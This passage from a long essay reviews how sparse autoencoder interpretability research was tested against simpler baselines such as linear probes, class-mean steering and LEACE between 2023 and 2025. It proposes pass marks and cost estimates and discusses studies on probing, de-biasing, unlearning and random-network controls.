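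It is less clear how much they would have learned from a loss. In reply to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), Kantamneni and Engels's blog post about their paper, one reader argued that even a perfect SAE might lose this test. The model may not represent the concept cleanly at the chosen layer, or at any layer. A linear probe can then combine many weakly related directions, but a sparse probe can't. A complex concept might also break down into more simple ones than the *k* latents allow. The reader suggested running every method at several layers. Another commenter agreed that this would be fairer to SAEs in principle, but would have been surprised if it changed much.

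Sam Marks, a researcher who had used SAEs in his own work, made a related objection to the DeepMind team's experiments. He thought sparse probing tests the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false even if the SAE is perfect. He thought a fairer test was to let people read the descriptions of the latents and discard the irrelevant ones before training the probe. A team could have tried this in 2023, since automatic descriptions of latents already existed. Smith and colleagues now partly agree, and say they are more confused than before about whether even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on shifted data.

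These objections make a loss at detection weaker evidence against SAEs as a whole, but the test is still informative because detection was one of the uses people had hoped for.

### Steering and removal

For steering, the natural baseline is the difference of class means:

$$v=\text{mean}(h \mid \text{concept present})-\text{mean}(h \mid \text{concept absent})$$

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of $v$ to the activation $h$, giving $h+\alpha v$. Three lines of work from 2023 used variants of this method. Activation addition sets $v$ to the difference between the activations for two opposite prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Inference-time intervention adds a direction for truthfulness, and representation engineering covers a family of such methods for reading and controlling concepts. Steering with an SAE uses the decoder column $d_i$ of one latent as $v$.

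A small example, invented for illustration, shows why a linear probe can be the best detector but a poor choice for steering and removal. Suppose that activations have two numbers. A concept $y$ is either +1 or −1, and $n$ is unrelated noise that averages zero. The activation is

$$h=(y+n,\; n)$$

The best detector subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise and gives exactly $y$. Its direction is (1, −1). The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference points along (1, 0).

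Deleting the direction (1, 0) leaves only the second number, $n$, which carries no information about the concept. Deleting the detector's direction leaves the part of the activation along (1, 1), which is proportional to $y+2n$, and a new classifier can still recover the concept from this, though less accurately. The detector's direction also works badly for steering, because adding it lowers the unrelated second number. This fits what the students found in Llama-2-7b-chat, although they suspected that their probe had picked up accidental patterns in the data.

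So a steering test against linear probes alone would have been too easy for SAEs. A fair test has to include the difference of class means, and it also has to settle two details in advance:

- *How to choose the latent.* A team could pick the latent that differs most between labelled texts, which gives the SAE the same information as the baseline. Or it could pick one by reading descriptions, which would test whether SAEs can save people the work of labelling. Both are worth running.
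- *How hard to push.* A larger $\alpha$ produces more of the concept and worse text. The students used the same set of strengths for every direction, but a latent and a class-means direction may need different strengths to work well. It is safer to try several and compare how much of the concept each method produces at equal perplexity.

Prompting is the cheapest baseline, but it would have been awkward to include in 2023. The Pythia models were trained only to continue text, so asking one to write more cheerfully would do little. A team could have started the text with a few cheerful sentences instead, but this is a weaker baseline than asking a chat model.

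To test removal, the team would subtract latent $i$'s contribution from the activation, replacing $h$ with $h-z_i d_i$, then train a new classifier for the concept and compare the result with LEACE. The students found that the new classifier needs fresh training data, because it fell to chance when they reused the data that had been used to find the direction, but recovered some of the concept when they used new data from the same source. A large dictionary can split a concept among several latents, so the team should also remove two, four, eight and so on. It should track how much worse the model gets at predicting unrelated text, because otherwise a method could score best by deleting nearly everything.

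### A pass mark fixed in advance

A team that runs this many comparisons will almost certainly find a few that SAEs win. It therefore needs to write down beforehand what would count as success. These are the author's suggestions:

| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Controls | Latents from the trained network beat those from the shuffled network, the random dictionary and ICA on most detection tasks |
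| Detection | On shifted data, one SAE probe chosen in advance beats one linear probe on average over tasks, with a 95% interval above zero |
| Steering | At equal fluency, a latent produces at least as much of the concept as the difference of class means, for most concepts |
| Removal | A new classifier recovers no more than it does after LEACE, and the model loses no more accuracy on unrelated text |

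On ordinary data, Kantamneni and colleagues used a rule that they call the quiver of arrows. They picked the best baseline for each task using validation data, which they had held back from training, and recorded its AUC on the test data. Then they added SAE probes to the set of methods, picked again, and recorded the new AUC:

$$\Delta=\text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{baselines and SAE probes})-\text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{baselines})$$

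If $\Delta$ is positive on average, someone who already has the baselines would benefit from having SAE probes too. The team has to choose the method for each task using validation data, because a real user doesn't know the test scores. Suppose two methods are equally good, and on each task the second scores either 0.02 higher or 0.02 lower than the first by luck. Someone who looks at the test scores and keeps the better method will appear to gain 0.01 per task from the second one. Choosing on validation data doesn't work when those data don't resemble the test data, as with shifted data, so there the team should name one baseline and one SAE probe before it starts.

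The history of this study shows how much such rules matter. In their first write-up, after a two-week research sprint with over 60 datasets, Kantamneni and Engels concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to the toolkit. In their February 2025 paper, at most about four months later, they concluded that SAE probes were not a useful addition.

Some early results had looked good. SAE probes beat the best of five baselines in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. When the pair flipped 30% of the training labels to simulate careless labelling, SAE probes won on about 40% of datasets, and at higher flip rates they won on more than 60%. The pair also found a latent that seemed to identify ungrammatical sentences more accurately than the dataset's labels. Many of the sentences that it flagged but the dataset labelled grammatical did contain errors.

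Four of these advantages shrank or disappeared when they tried harder with the baselines:

- *Noisy labels.* The wins had depended on looking at the test scores. With only validation data, they couldn't reliably tell when to use the SAE probe.
- *Mislabelled sentences.* An ordinary logistic regression probe also picked out sentences with wrong grammar labels.
- *Accidental patterns.* One latent distinguished text by ChatGPT from text by people mainly by responding to punctuation, because the ChatGPT samples more often ended in a period. At the suggestion of Neel Nanda, the paper's senior author, they ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it too was most active on punctuation.
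- *Whole texts.* When they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, rather than its value at the last token, SAE probes went from winning 2.2% of the time to 19.6%. Then they built a baseline that could also draw on the whole text, by learning which tokens to attend to, and the figure fell to 8.7%.

The last pattern also partly explains an earlier positive result from Anthropic, whose team had compared SAE probes with a weak whole-text baseline on a single dataset. In their blog post, the authors explained what drove the first version: "We really wanted SAEs to win!"

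A quick test in 2023 could easily have been favorable too, and given people who were already enthusiastic a result to quote. But the result in the first write-up was favorable partly because the researchers had not settled what they were looking for. Even there, SAE probes lost most of the comparisons. They would probably have failed if the pass mark had been beating baselines on average with few training examples, but would have passed if it had been only winning on very noisy labels.

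The film-review test had the opposite problem. Its result was negative, but a closer look partly explained that away, and its author stopped there. So quick tests can mislead in either direction, and the remedy in both cases is to set aside time to check the result.

### What nobody could test yet

The students had found their baseline directions in a seven-billion-parameter chat model, while the public SAEs were for models with at most a few hundred million parameters. The most relevant safety tasks, such as spotting harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), need a model that can understand the request.

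A team could have tried to train an SAE on the larger model. Llama-2-7b has 4,096 numbers per token in its residual stream. A dictionary twice that wide, with the encoder and decoder sharing weights as in Cunningham and colleagues' work, would have about 34 million weights (8,192 × 4,096), compared with the model's 7 billion. But nobody had shown in 2023 how to train a good SAE at that scale, so critics could have blamed a bad result on undertraining. The film-review test had already faced a similar problem.

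A failed test on a smaller model could also have been explained away, since people could say that SAEs only become useful in more capable models. Later work gives some evidence on a related question, whether better training methods would have rescued a failed test. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B, ranging from the October 2023 design to one from December 2024. The newer designs did slightly better at detection, but the difference was not statistically significant. This makes it less likely that a detection test in 2023 would have failed only because the method was new, though it doesn't show what a test on a small model would have missed.

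In 2023 there was no ready-made test of whether SAEs help with discovery, because nobody published a blind search for a planted goal with SAEs until 2025. A researcher could have run a smaller test by planting a spurious pattern in a labelled dataset, for example by adding a period to most of the spam messages. Two groups of colleagues who didn't know what to look for would then search the dataset, one using an SAE with readable latents and the other using a linear probe and the texts that most strongly activate it. The researcher would compare how long each group took to find the pattern.

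This is the author's proposal, but it builds on a point Kantamneni and Engels made about their own work. They eventually found the same dataset problems with baselines, but SAEs made the problems considerably easier to find because tools for reading latents already existed. They also doubted that their baseline would work if the accidental pattern was only the second or third most important one. A test with a time limit might therefore have favored SAEs, and it would have covered the use for which they have the strongest case. A positive result would have shown that SAEs help find problems in data, but not that they can find a hidden goal in a model.

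### Compute, people and time

All the estimates in this part are the author's own, though some rest on figures from the studies.

Compute would have been the smallest cost. Each of Cunningham and colleagues' training runs took less than an hour on one GPU. A thorough set of controls might use both Pythia models, with trained and shuffled weights, at three layers, with five sparsity penalties and three random starts. That makes

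$$2\times 2\times 3\times 5\times 3=180$$

runs, or at most 180 GPU-hours. At two dollars an hour this is $360. These SAEs were probably on the small side, since some of them had seen only about 7 million distinct activations, compared with the 8 billion in Anthropic's main run. Training ten times longer would raise the bill to about $3,600.

Running the model on the detection tasks would add little compute. With 1,024 training texts and an average of 1,945 test texts for each of the 83 older tasks, a team would need about 246,000 texts. Even if every text were 1,024 tokens, the longest the study allowed, the total would be about 252 million tokens, around 3% of the number Anthropic had used to train one SAE.

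People's time is harder to estimate, because none of the studies reports its hours. The best guide is the Kantamneni and Engels project. Two people spent two weeks, or about one person-month, on the first write-up, which was too favorable. The paper followed at most four months later, so if both worked full time, the careful version took up to eight more person-months. The paper covered more datasets and conditions than a first test would need, so this is a generous upper limit for detection.

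| Part of the protocol | Low (person-months) | High (person-months) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing down the tests and pass marks | 0.25 | 0.5 | Guess |
| Controls | 0.5 | 1 | Two 2023 papers had already done most of them |
| Detection | 1 | 8 | The two-week sprint; the time until the final paper |
| Steering | 1 | 2 | The student project had a working setup, but on another model |
| Removal | 0.5 | 1 | As for steering |
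| Total | 3.25 | 12.5 | |

A team of three would therefore have needed between about five weeks and a little over four months. If it had started in October 2023, when Anthropic's paper came out, it would have finished between mid-November and mid-February. The later part of this range is more likely, because SAEs were harder to work with in 2023 than in 2025, when public tools and large collections of trained SAEs existed. The estimate also includes the time to find better baselines, which changed Kantamneni and Engels's results.

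The whole protocol would have fitted inside the six months in which DeepMind's team felt it had learned little either way.

### Stopping everyone, or assigning three people

"Test first" could mean that nobody builds larger SAEs until the tests are finished. By the estimate above, that would delay scaling by one to four months. If thirty people were working on SAEs full time in late 2023, which is a guess, a four-month pause would lose about 120 person-months of work, ten times what the test itself would take. The actual loss would be smaller, since those people would do something else useful in the meantime. Nobody could have enforced such a pause across several companies and dozens of independent researchers, so it could only have been a rule within one team.

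More seriously, a complete stop on scaling until SAEs pass would block the experiment that could show whether a failure was only due to small scale. If SAEs had failed on small models, their supporters would most naturally have said that the models or the dictionaries were too small, and the only way to check that is to train bigger ones.

Three people could instead run the tests while everyone else carries on, which would delay only what those three would otherwise have built. Even if SAEs fail, the team can rerun the tests on each new SAE to see whether anything improves. Smith and colleagues chose their task partly for this reason.

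When tests run in parallel with other work, people may ignore the results. The students' comparison of baselines became one figure in a long paper. The film-review test attracted a few comments, and its author did not follow up on steering or removal. Stopping everything at least forces people to look at the outcome. A team lead could get some of that effect without stopping other work by agreeing to the pass marks before the test starts and tying one decision to them, such as whether to pay for the next large training run. Small experiments would continue whatever the result, but after a failure, anyone who wanted to spend more would have to justify it.

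## 2024: larger dictionaries, better reconstruction and few comparisons

For most of 2024, SAE researchers worked on a single trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active latents. They counted a new design as progress if it reconstructed activations more accurately at the same L0, the average number of active latents. Few also compared SAEs with other methods, as Kantamneni and Engels pointed out in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. They argued that without measurable gains on a useful task, it isn't clear whether anyone is getting better at understanding models.

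### What counted as a better SAE

The Gated SAE shows how careful this work could be, and where it stopped. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted to fix shrinkage. An ordinary encoder uses one calculation to decide both which latents are active and how strong they are, so a penalty meant to keep the list short also pushes the strengths down. The Google DeepMind team split the calculation in two:

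$$z = \mathbf{1}[W_{gate}\,h + b_{gate} > 0]\odot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{mag}\,h + b_{mag})$$

The bracketed part is a gate, equal to 1 if the latent is on and 0 if it is off. The ReLU part sets the latent's strength, and $\odot$ multiplies the two parts for each latent. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate. In the earlier example with five concepts, shrinking the legal latent from 1 to 0.95 could lower the loss, but with a gate it would not.

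Training a Gated SAE takes up to 50% more compute per step. To keep the comparison fair, the team gave the ordinary SAEs dictionaries that were 50% larger. They then measured L0 and "loss recovered", the score on which Anthropic's one-layer dictionary had reached 79%:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1-\frac{L_{\text{SAE}}-L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the prediction loss of the unmodified model, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace it. Gated SAEs did better at every site the team tested in a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. They typically needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction.

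Rajamanoharan and colleagues knew this didn't show the latents were more useful. They wrote that there was "no consensus" on how to assess usefulness for downstream tasks, and used readability as a stand-in. Twelve raters, all team members or their colleagues, judged 342 latents without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. On a scale from 0 (not interpretable) to 2 (interpretable), Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26. The team concluded that latents from the two kinds of SAE were similarly readable.

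The new design was clearly better than the older SAE at reconstruction and about equally readable, and nobody knew what the better reconstruction was useful for. The team had worked to make the comparison fair to the older SAE, but every method they compared was an SAE.

Anthropic's team had already warned that this score makes an SAE look better than it is. If a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 2.2 with the reconstruction, and would be 12 with zeros in its place, the SAE recovers 98% of the loss. But an increase of 0.2 can be the difference between a strong model and a much weaker one. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported a real example in June 2024. Their largest SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this measure, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They proposed compute as a more natural measure.

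### What scaling settled

At the start of the year, it was unclear whether SAEs would work on large models. In May, Anthropic published results from three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, its mid-sized commercial model at the time. The researchers found many readable latents, some of which responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. They could also change the model's output by turning up chosen latents. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, but only 12 million were alive.

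Gao and colleagues greatly reduced the number of dead latents. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. Up to 90% of latents died in their tests without such measures, but only 7% were dead in a 16-million-latent dictionary trained with them on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens.

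Their scaling results were less encouraging for anyone hoping for a complete list of concepts. Larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. The error also seemed to have a floor that no number of latents would remove. They fitted this formula for a dictionary with $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active at a time:

$$L(n,k)=e^{-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\ln k\ln n}+e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}$$

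$L$ is the reconstruction error as a share of the error from always guessing the average activation. With 32 active latents out of 16 million, the first term is about 0.10 and the second about 0.20. Doubling the dictionary would reduce the first term by about 0.01 and wouldn't change the second. The formula is only a fit and might fail at untested sizes, but it implies that most of the error at that setting would remain however large the dictionary became. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that sparse sums of directions can't capture.

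### OpenAI's probe score

Gao and colleagues said plainly that reconstruction and sparsity were not the real goal, and they proposed several other measures. One came close to a downstream test. They collected 61 datasets with yes-or-no labels, on properties such as sentiment and language, and asked whether the SAE had a latent for each property. For every task they trained a tiny classifier on each latent separately and kept the best result:

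$$\min_{i,w,b}\;-\mathbb{E}\big[y\ln\sigma(wz_i+b)+(1-y)\ln(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\big]$$

Here $y$ is the label (1 or 0), and $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ before the encoder sets the weaker latents to zero. The function $\sigma$ turns $wz_i+b$ into a probability, and the whole expression is the classifier's average error, so lower is better. The baseline applied the same procedure to the individual numbers in the residual stream.

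SAE latents beat that baseline substantially on GPT-2 small, a public model, and also beat it on GPT-4. The score improved during training even though SAE training did not use the labels. It generally improved with larger dictionaries, while allowing more active latents raised it up to a point and then lowered it. These results show that SAEs were learning something about properties people care about, which reconstruction error cannot show.

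But the baseline was weak, as the five-concept example from earlier shows. Neither neuron can pick out cooking on its own, since the first has the same value for cooking and computer code, and the second is higher for legal language than for cooking. The cooking latent separates it perfectly, but so does a linear probe that reads both neurons. Under superposition, single neurons should do badly, so beating them is evidence that SAEs undo some superposition, but someone who wants to detect cooking would use the linear probe.

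The score also gives large dictionaries an advantage unrelated to their quality. It uses only the best latent, and a dictionary with a million latents has far more chances to match by luck than a residual stream with 768 dimensions. Comparing against a random dictionary of the same size would have measured this effect. Gao and colleagues noted a different limitation, that the score depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

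They had already gathered the labelled data and run the models on it, so training an ordinary linear probe for each of the 61 tasks would have taken almost no extra work. The comparison would have shown people in June 2024 how SAEs performed against the method they would have to replace. Even if the linear probes had done better, that would not have shown that SAEs were useless, for the reasons researchers later gave about sparse probing.

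### What DeepMind learned in six months

In an April 2024 update on its work, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on SAEs. Neither goal required an SAE to outperform another method on any task.

Much of the update discussed how hard it was to tell whether an SAE was any good. Experiments on language models were slow and had no known right answer, so the team tried simpler models. They trained SAEs on Tracr models, which are transformers built from a known program, and ran into various difficulties. They also tried a model from *Toy Models of Superposition* but found it too simple to stand in for a language model. Gemini explained a latent that the researchers had been unable to explain, but they warned that automatic interpretation could introduce systematic biases.

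One team worked with a rival method, using an SAE to split steering directions from earlier research into latents. They could sometimes build a better steering direction from the latents, but in other cases they struggled to. This mixed result was a good reason to run a proper comparison, though the team presented it as an early finding to share with colleagues.

The April update came out six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. The team later said that in those months it had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation readable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists only two gains from the period, that nothing broke when SAEs were scaled up and that some new designs had lower error. The April update is consistent with this. It contains better training recipes and several negative results, but it doesn't answer the question of readability. The team's later complaint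 is about how slowly it learned, which would count against its choices even if SAEs had turned out well.

### Removing gender from a job classifier

Some researchers did run comparisons in 2024. In the best known, *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (March 2024) used SAE latents to repair a classifier that had learned the wrong thing.

They used short professional biographies and trained a linear probe on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the probe could succeed by detecting gender. On balanced test data it got the profession right 61.9% of the time. The repair method, called SHIFT, works as follows:

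1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's answer. Switching off latents one by one would be slow, so the team used gradients to estimate many effects at once.
2. Have a person look at the most influential latents and mark those that have nothing to do with the profession.
3. Switch off the marked latents and, optionally, retrain the probe on the same biased data.

The person doesn't need data that separates gender from profession or advance knowledge that gender is the problem. This is realistic, since whoever trains a classifier may not know what else it has learned. The main competing method was concept bottleneck probing, which gives the classifier only measures of how closely a text matches a set of chosen concepts.

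A year later, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* (2025) tested a simpler alternative, which deletes pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the biographies and trains an ordinary probe on the rest.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased data | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 67.7% |
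| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words deleted, probe at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the one the classifier gets wrong most often out of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Deleting words matched the best SAE result, but did worse (86.5%) when the probe used layer 4, the layer Marks and colleagues used.

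The same post also shows why SHIFT had worked. Of the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues switched off, ten came from the SAE on the embedding, where the model has looked up each token but not yet combined it with its neighbors. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Much of the repair therefore came from latents that recognize particular words, and one can find words without an SAE.

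A commenter on the post who accepted the criticism distinguished between downstream tests of whether a method works as intended, which SHIFT did, and tests of whether it beats simpler methods, which SHIFT did not do here. The commenter added that the two are connected, because if SHIFT only works when it amounts to deleting words, it may fail wherever deleting words fails. However, deleting words requires someone to have noticed the gender problem already, while a person reading latents might discover it. The biographies could not test that advantage, because everyone involved already knew about the problem.

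Anyone could have run the word-deletion baseline in a day or so in March 2024. The post's author had the results in December 2024 but did not publish them until 2025.

### Editing, erasing and suppressing

Marks and colleagues chose a reasonable baseline, but not the strongest one. Four later comparisons in 2024 tested whether researchers could use SAEs to make a specific change to a model, with mixed results.

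Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, tested SAEs on sentences like the one about Alice and Bob, where the model must work out who receives the gift. SAEs that keep only the top *k* latents were almost as good for editing the model's answer as supervised features, which come from labelled examples and served as the benchmark. These SAEs and Gated SAEs also generally did better than other designs, so on at least one task, the designs that had been better at reconstruction were also more useful. The task was narrow, with only a few properties to edit.

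In September, Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger reported a less favorable result for SAEs. They tested whether SAEs for GPT-2 small could separate two facts about a city (its country and its continent) well enough to change one without changing the other. They compared four public SAEs with the model's own neurons and with directions learned from labels. The SAEs struggled to match even the neurons, and none came close to the learned directions.

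In October, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried a task with an obvious link to safety. They tried to make Google's small Gemma chat models forget dangerous biology while keeping all their other knowledge. They measured knowledge of dangerous biology with 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Because a model can guess one answer in four correctly, they kept only questions that it answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options, which left 172 questions for one of the two models.

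Their method selected latents that were often active on text about bioweapons and rarely active on Wikipedia text. Whenever one of these latents became active, they replaced its value with a fixed negative number. Setting it to zero had almost no effect. On one question about bacteria in bats, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99% when the latent was set to zero, but gave a wrong answer a probability above 99% when it was set to about −20.

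The baseline was RMU, which fine-tunes the model to distort its activations on dangerous text and preserve them on ordinary text. With the right settings, both methods removed a similar amount of knowledge. The SAE method did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, though it seemed to do less damage to the model's general ability to predict text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the way of intervening on them would have to improve a lot before the method could compete.

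To check what the latents contributed, they also kept each chosen latent as the trigger but pushed the activation along the direction of a randomly chosen latent. This worked much worse on one Gemma model but just as well on the other. The second result suggests that the SAE was detecting when to trigger a general disruption in that model, which many other detectors could also do.

However, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) defends a version of the same approach. In December 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues at Tilde Research also reported that SAEs beat the baselines they tried on a practical task, getting a model to write test code without regular expressions (compact patterns for matching text). They suppressed the relevant latents only where those latents were active.

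To make such tests routine, Karvonen also worked with Rager and colleagues, including Marks and Nanda, to turn SHIFT into an automatic score by having a language model judge the latents instead of a person. They described the lack of good performance metrics as a major bottleneck and said earlier work had relied largely on proxies that need no labels.

### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, before Anthropic published its Claude 3 Sonnet paper, Casper listed ten things the paper might do and gave each a probability. The table below shortens his wording, which comes from the prediction market question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* on Manifold. The outcomes are Casper's own judgements from *EIS XIII* (2024), which he posted the day the paper came out.

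| What the paper might do | Probability | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that people find the texts that activate latents coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Turn up or down latents that someone picked because they looked readable | 95% | Yes |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tune a model through its latents and beat standard cheap fine-tuning | 20% | No |
| Show that a model running through its SAE loses abilities that the SAE never saw in training | 20% | No |
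| Find and fix a harmful behavior that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
| Find and fix a flaw that was not in the SAE's training data | 5% | No |
| Use the SAE to flag unusual inputs | 15% | No |
| Train the model to withstand disturbances to its latents | 10% | No |
| Make edits that nobody had chosen by looking at latents first | 5% | No |

Casper expected the top three because researchers had done all of them before, and he noted that none would show that SAEs were competitive with other techniques. He thought most of the rest would have been useful only if the SAE also outperformed a suitable alternative method.

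He gave the paper $1-p$ points for each thing it did and subtracted $p$ points for each thing it didn't do, where $p$ was the probability he had assigned to the paper doing it. The three successes added 0.26 points and the seven failures subtracted 1.00, for a total of −0.74. He concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations.

The score is weak evidence of that. His probabilities add up to 3.74, so he expected the paper to do between three and four of the ten things, and it did three. If the items were independent, his own numbers gave about a one in three chance that all of the last seven would fail. The paper did roughly what he had thought it would. His more important complaint was about the low expectations themselves, since he had thought it unlikely that a leading team would test SAEs against rivals, and it hadn't. (He also began to wonder whether Anthropic's approach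 was better explained as safety-washing than as practical safety work, which is a claim about motives that the predictions can't test.)

In the replies, Zack Davis asked whether the paper's steering examples counted as a practical task. Casper answered that the researchers had not fixed a list of edits in advance and had no baseline. He admitted that good comparisons would be hard, because an SAE needs a lot of compute before anyone can make the first edit, but he thought they were still needed. Aaron Scher suggested an easy comparison, which was to turn down the latents for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and see whether the model's score on a sycophancy benchmark changes. Ryan Greenblatt thought the work was useful but overrated by others, and said that trying less ambitious applications would be more informative about what to work on than looking at latents.

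Chris Leong made the best defence of Anthropic's choice. He wrote that it matters whether a method still works on large models, and that people could reasonably have argued beforehand that it would or wouldn't. On this view, it was sensible for Anthropic to run the scaling experiment, which only a company with a large model could do, and leave outsiders to run many of the missing tests. However, outsiders couldn't test the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries because Anthropic didn't release them, and the missing comparisons would have been easiest for Anthropic.

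Traders in the market bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved "no" in June 2025. Seven of the ten had a probability of 25% or less, so achieving eight was unlikely, and we can infer little from the outcome about how many they did achieve.

### When waiting became hard to defend

Early in 2024, a team could still argue for postponing comparisons because a bad result might only mean that its SAEs were too small or undertrained. That was a valid reason to interpret the results cautiously, but it didn't justify skipping the comparisons.

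By the end of June, the case for exploring SAEs before testing them on downstream tasks had lost most of its force. SAEs had worked on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and the training problems seen in smaller efforts had known fixes. Marks and colleagues had shown that an ordinary paper could include a downstream task and a rival method. OpenAI had set up 61 labelled tasks and needed only to add a linear probe to make a real comparison. Casper and several people who replied to him had said publicly what was missing. From then on, researchers were likely to learn less from the next large dictionary than from a comparison, and to spend more on it.

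Smaller teams could soon run such tests too. In the summer DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and Farrell and colleagues used one of them for their unlearning test. They did the project in a training program for new researchers, so by then a lack of money or access was not what kept researchers from running these tests.

DeepMind's researchers soon tested SAEs on downstream tasks. Conmy co-wrote the unlearning paper in October, and Nanda was the senior author of the probing study, first written up in the last months of the year. In December Nanda gave an invited talk, *Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), on how well SAEs had worked and what their biggest problems were. The team's delay was about four months counting from June, or closer to a year counting from the end of 2023, when nearly everything needed for a small test was already public.

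## January to March 2025: tests against baselines and DeepMind's decision

Between January and March 2025, four teams published comparisons that researchers had mostly skipped in 2024. In January, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and checked whether the usual quality scores were lower than for trained models. They first posted the study as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and later renamed it *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In *AxBench*, also from January, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with prompting and with simple directions. In February, Kantamneni and colleagues finished their study of 113 classification tasks. In March, Smith and colleagues reported how well SAEs had detected harmful requests and announced that they would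 put less effort into SAE research.

The four tests bear on different claims about SAEs:

| Study | What the SAEs had to do | Main comparison | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues | Score better on trained models than on random ones | The same models with random weights | Readability |
| Wu and colleagues | Detect and steer towards 500 concepts | Prompting, difference of class means | Detection, steering |
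| Kantamneni and colleagues | Classify texts under difficult conditions | Five ordinary kinds of classifier | Detection |
| Smith and colleagues | Flag harmful requests, including disguised ones | Linear probe | Detection, completeness |

Two of the teams used latents to find mistakes in their own datasets, though none of the teams had set out to test discovery.

### Readable latents from random networks

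Automated readability scores had already looked suspicious in 2023, when Anthropic's shuffled one-layer model got a higher median score than the trained one. Heap and colleagues ran this kind of control on much larger models, up to Pythia-6.9B. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- a copy in which random noise replaced all the weights, with the same average and spread as the originals
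- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers
- the model as it stood before any training, which Pythia's developers had published
- a control in which each token got a fresh random list of numbers every time it appeared, so that no word had a consistent meaning

They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model describe each one from texts that activated it. They then gave the model texts with some tokens marked, and it used the description to predict whether the latent activated on those tokens. The readability score was the model's AUC on this task.

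In Pythia-6.9B, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the control scored near chance. The random versions scored lower in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Reconstruction scores were broadly similar for trained and random models.

The team did find one difference, in how many distinct tokens each latent responded to. They measured it with entropy:

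$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of a latent's activity that falls on token $t$, counted over the texts that activate it most. A latent that responds only to the word "file" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, entropy was lower and did not rise across layers in the same way, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

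Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why a random network would give readable latents. Text may already consist of sparse, overlapping concepts, which a random network largely preserves, or the network may itself add such structure. They use toy models to show that both are plausible, but don't choose between them.

So a readable latent is weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. This doesn't mean that SAEs find nothing in trained models. Heap and colleagues point to earlier work on transformers trained on chess games, where SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They think that language may be unusual because its rare words already line up with meanings. But the 2023 case for SAEs in language models relied heavily on readability, and it used the same family of models. Researchers could have run this control then,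 although the cheap scoring method that Heap and colleagues used dates from 2024. (Others later ran the reverse control, with random dictionaries on trained models.)

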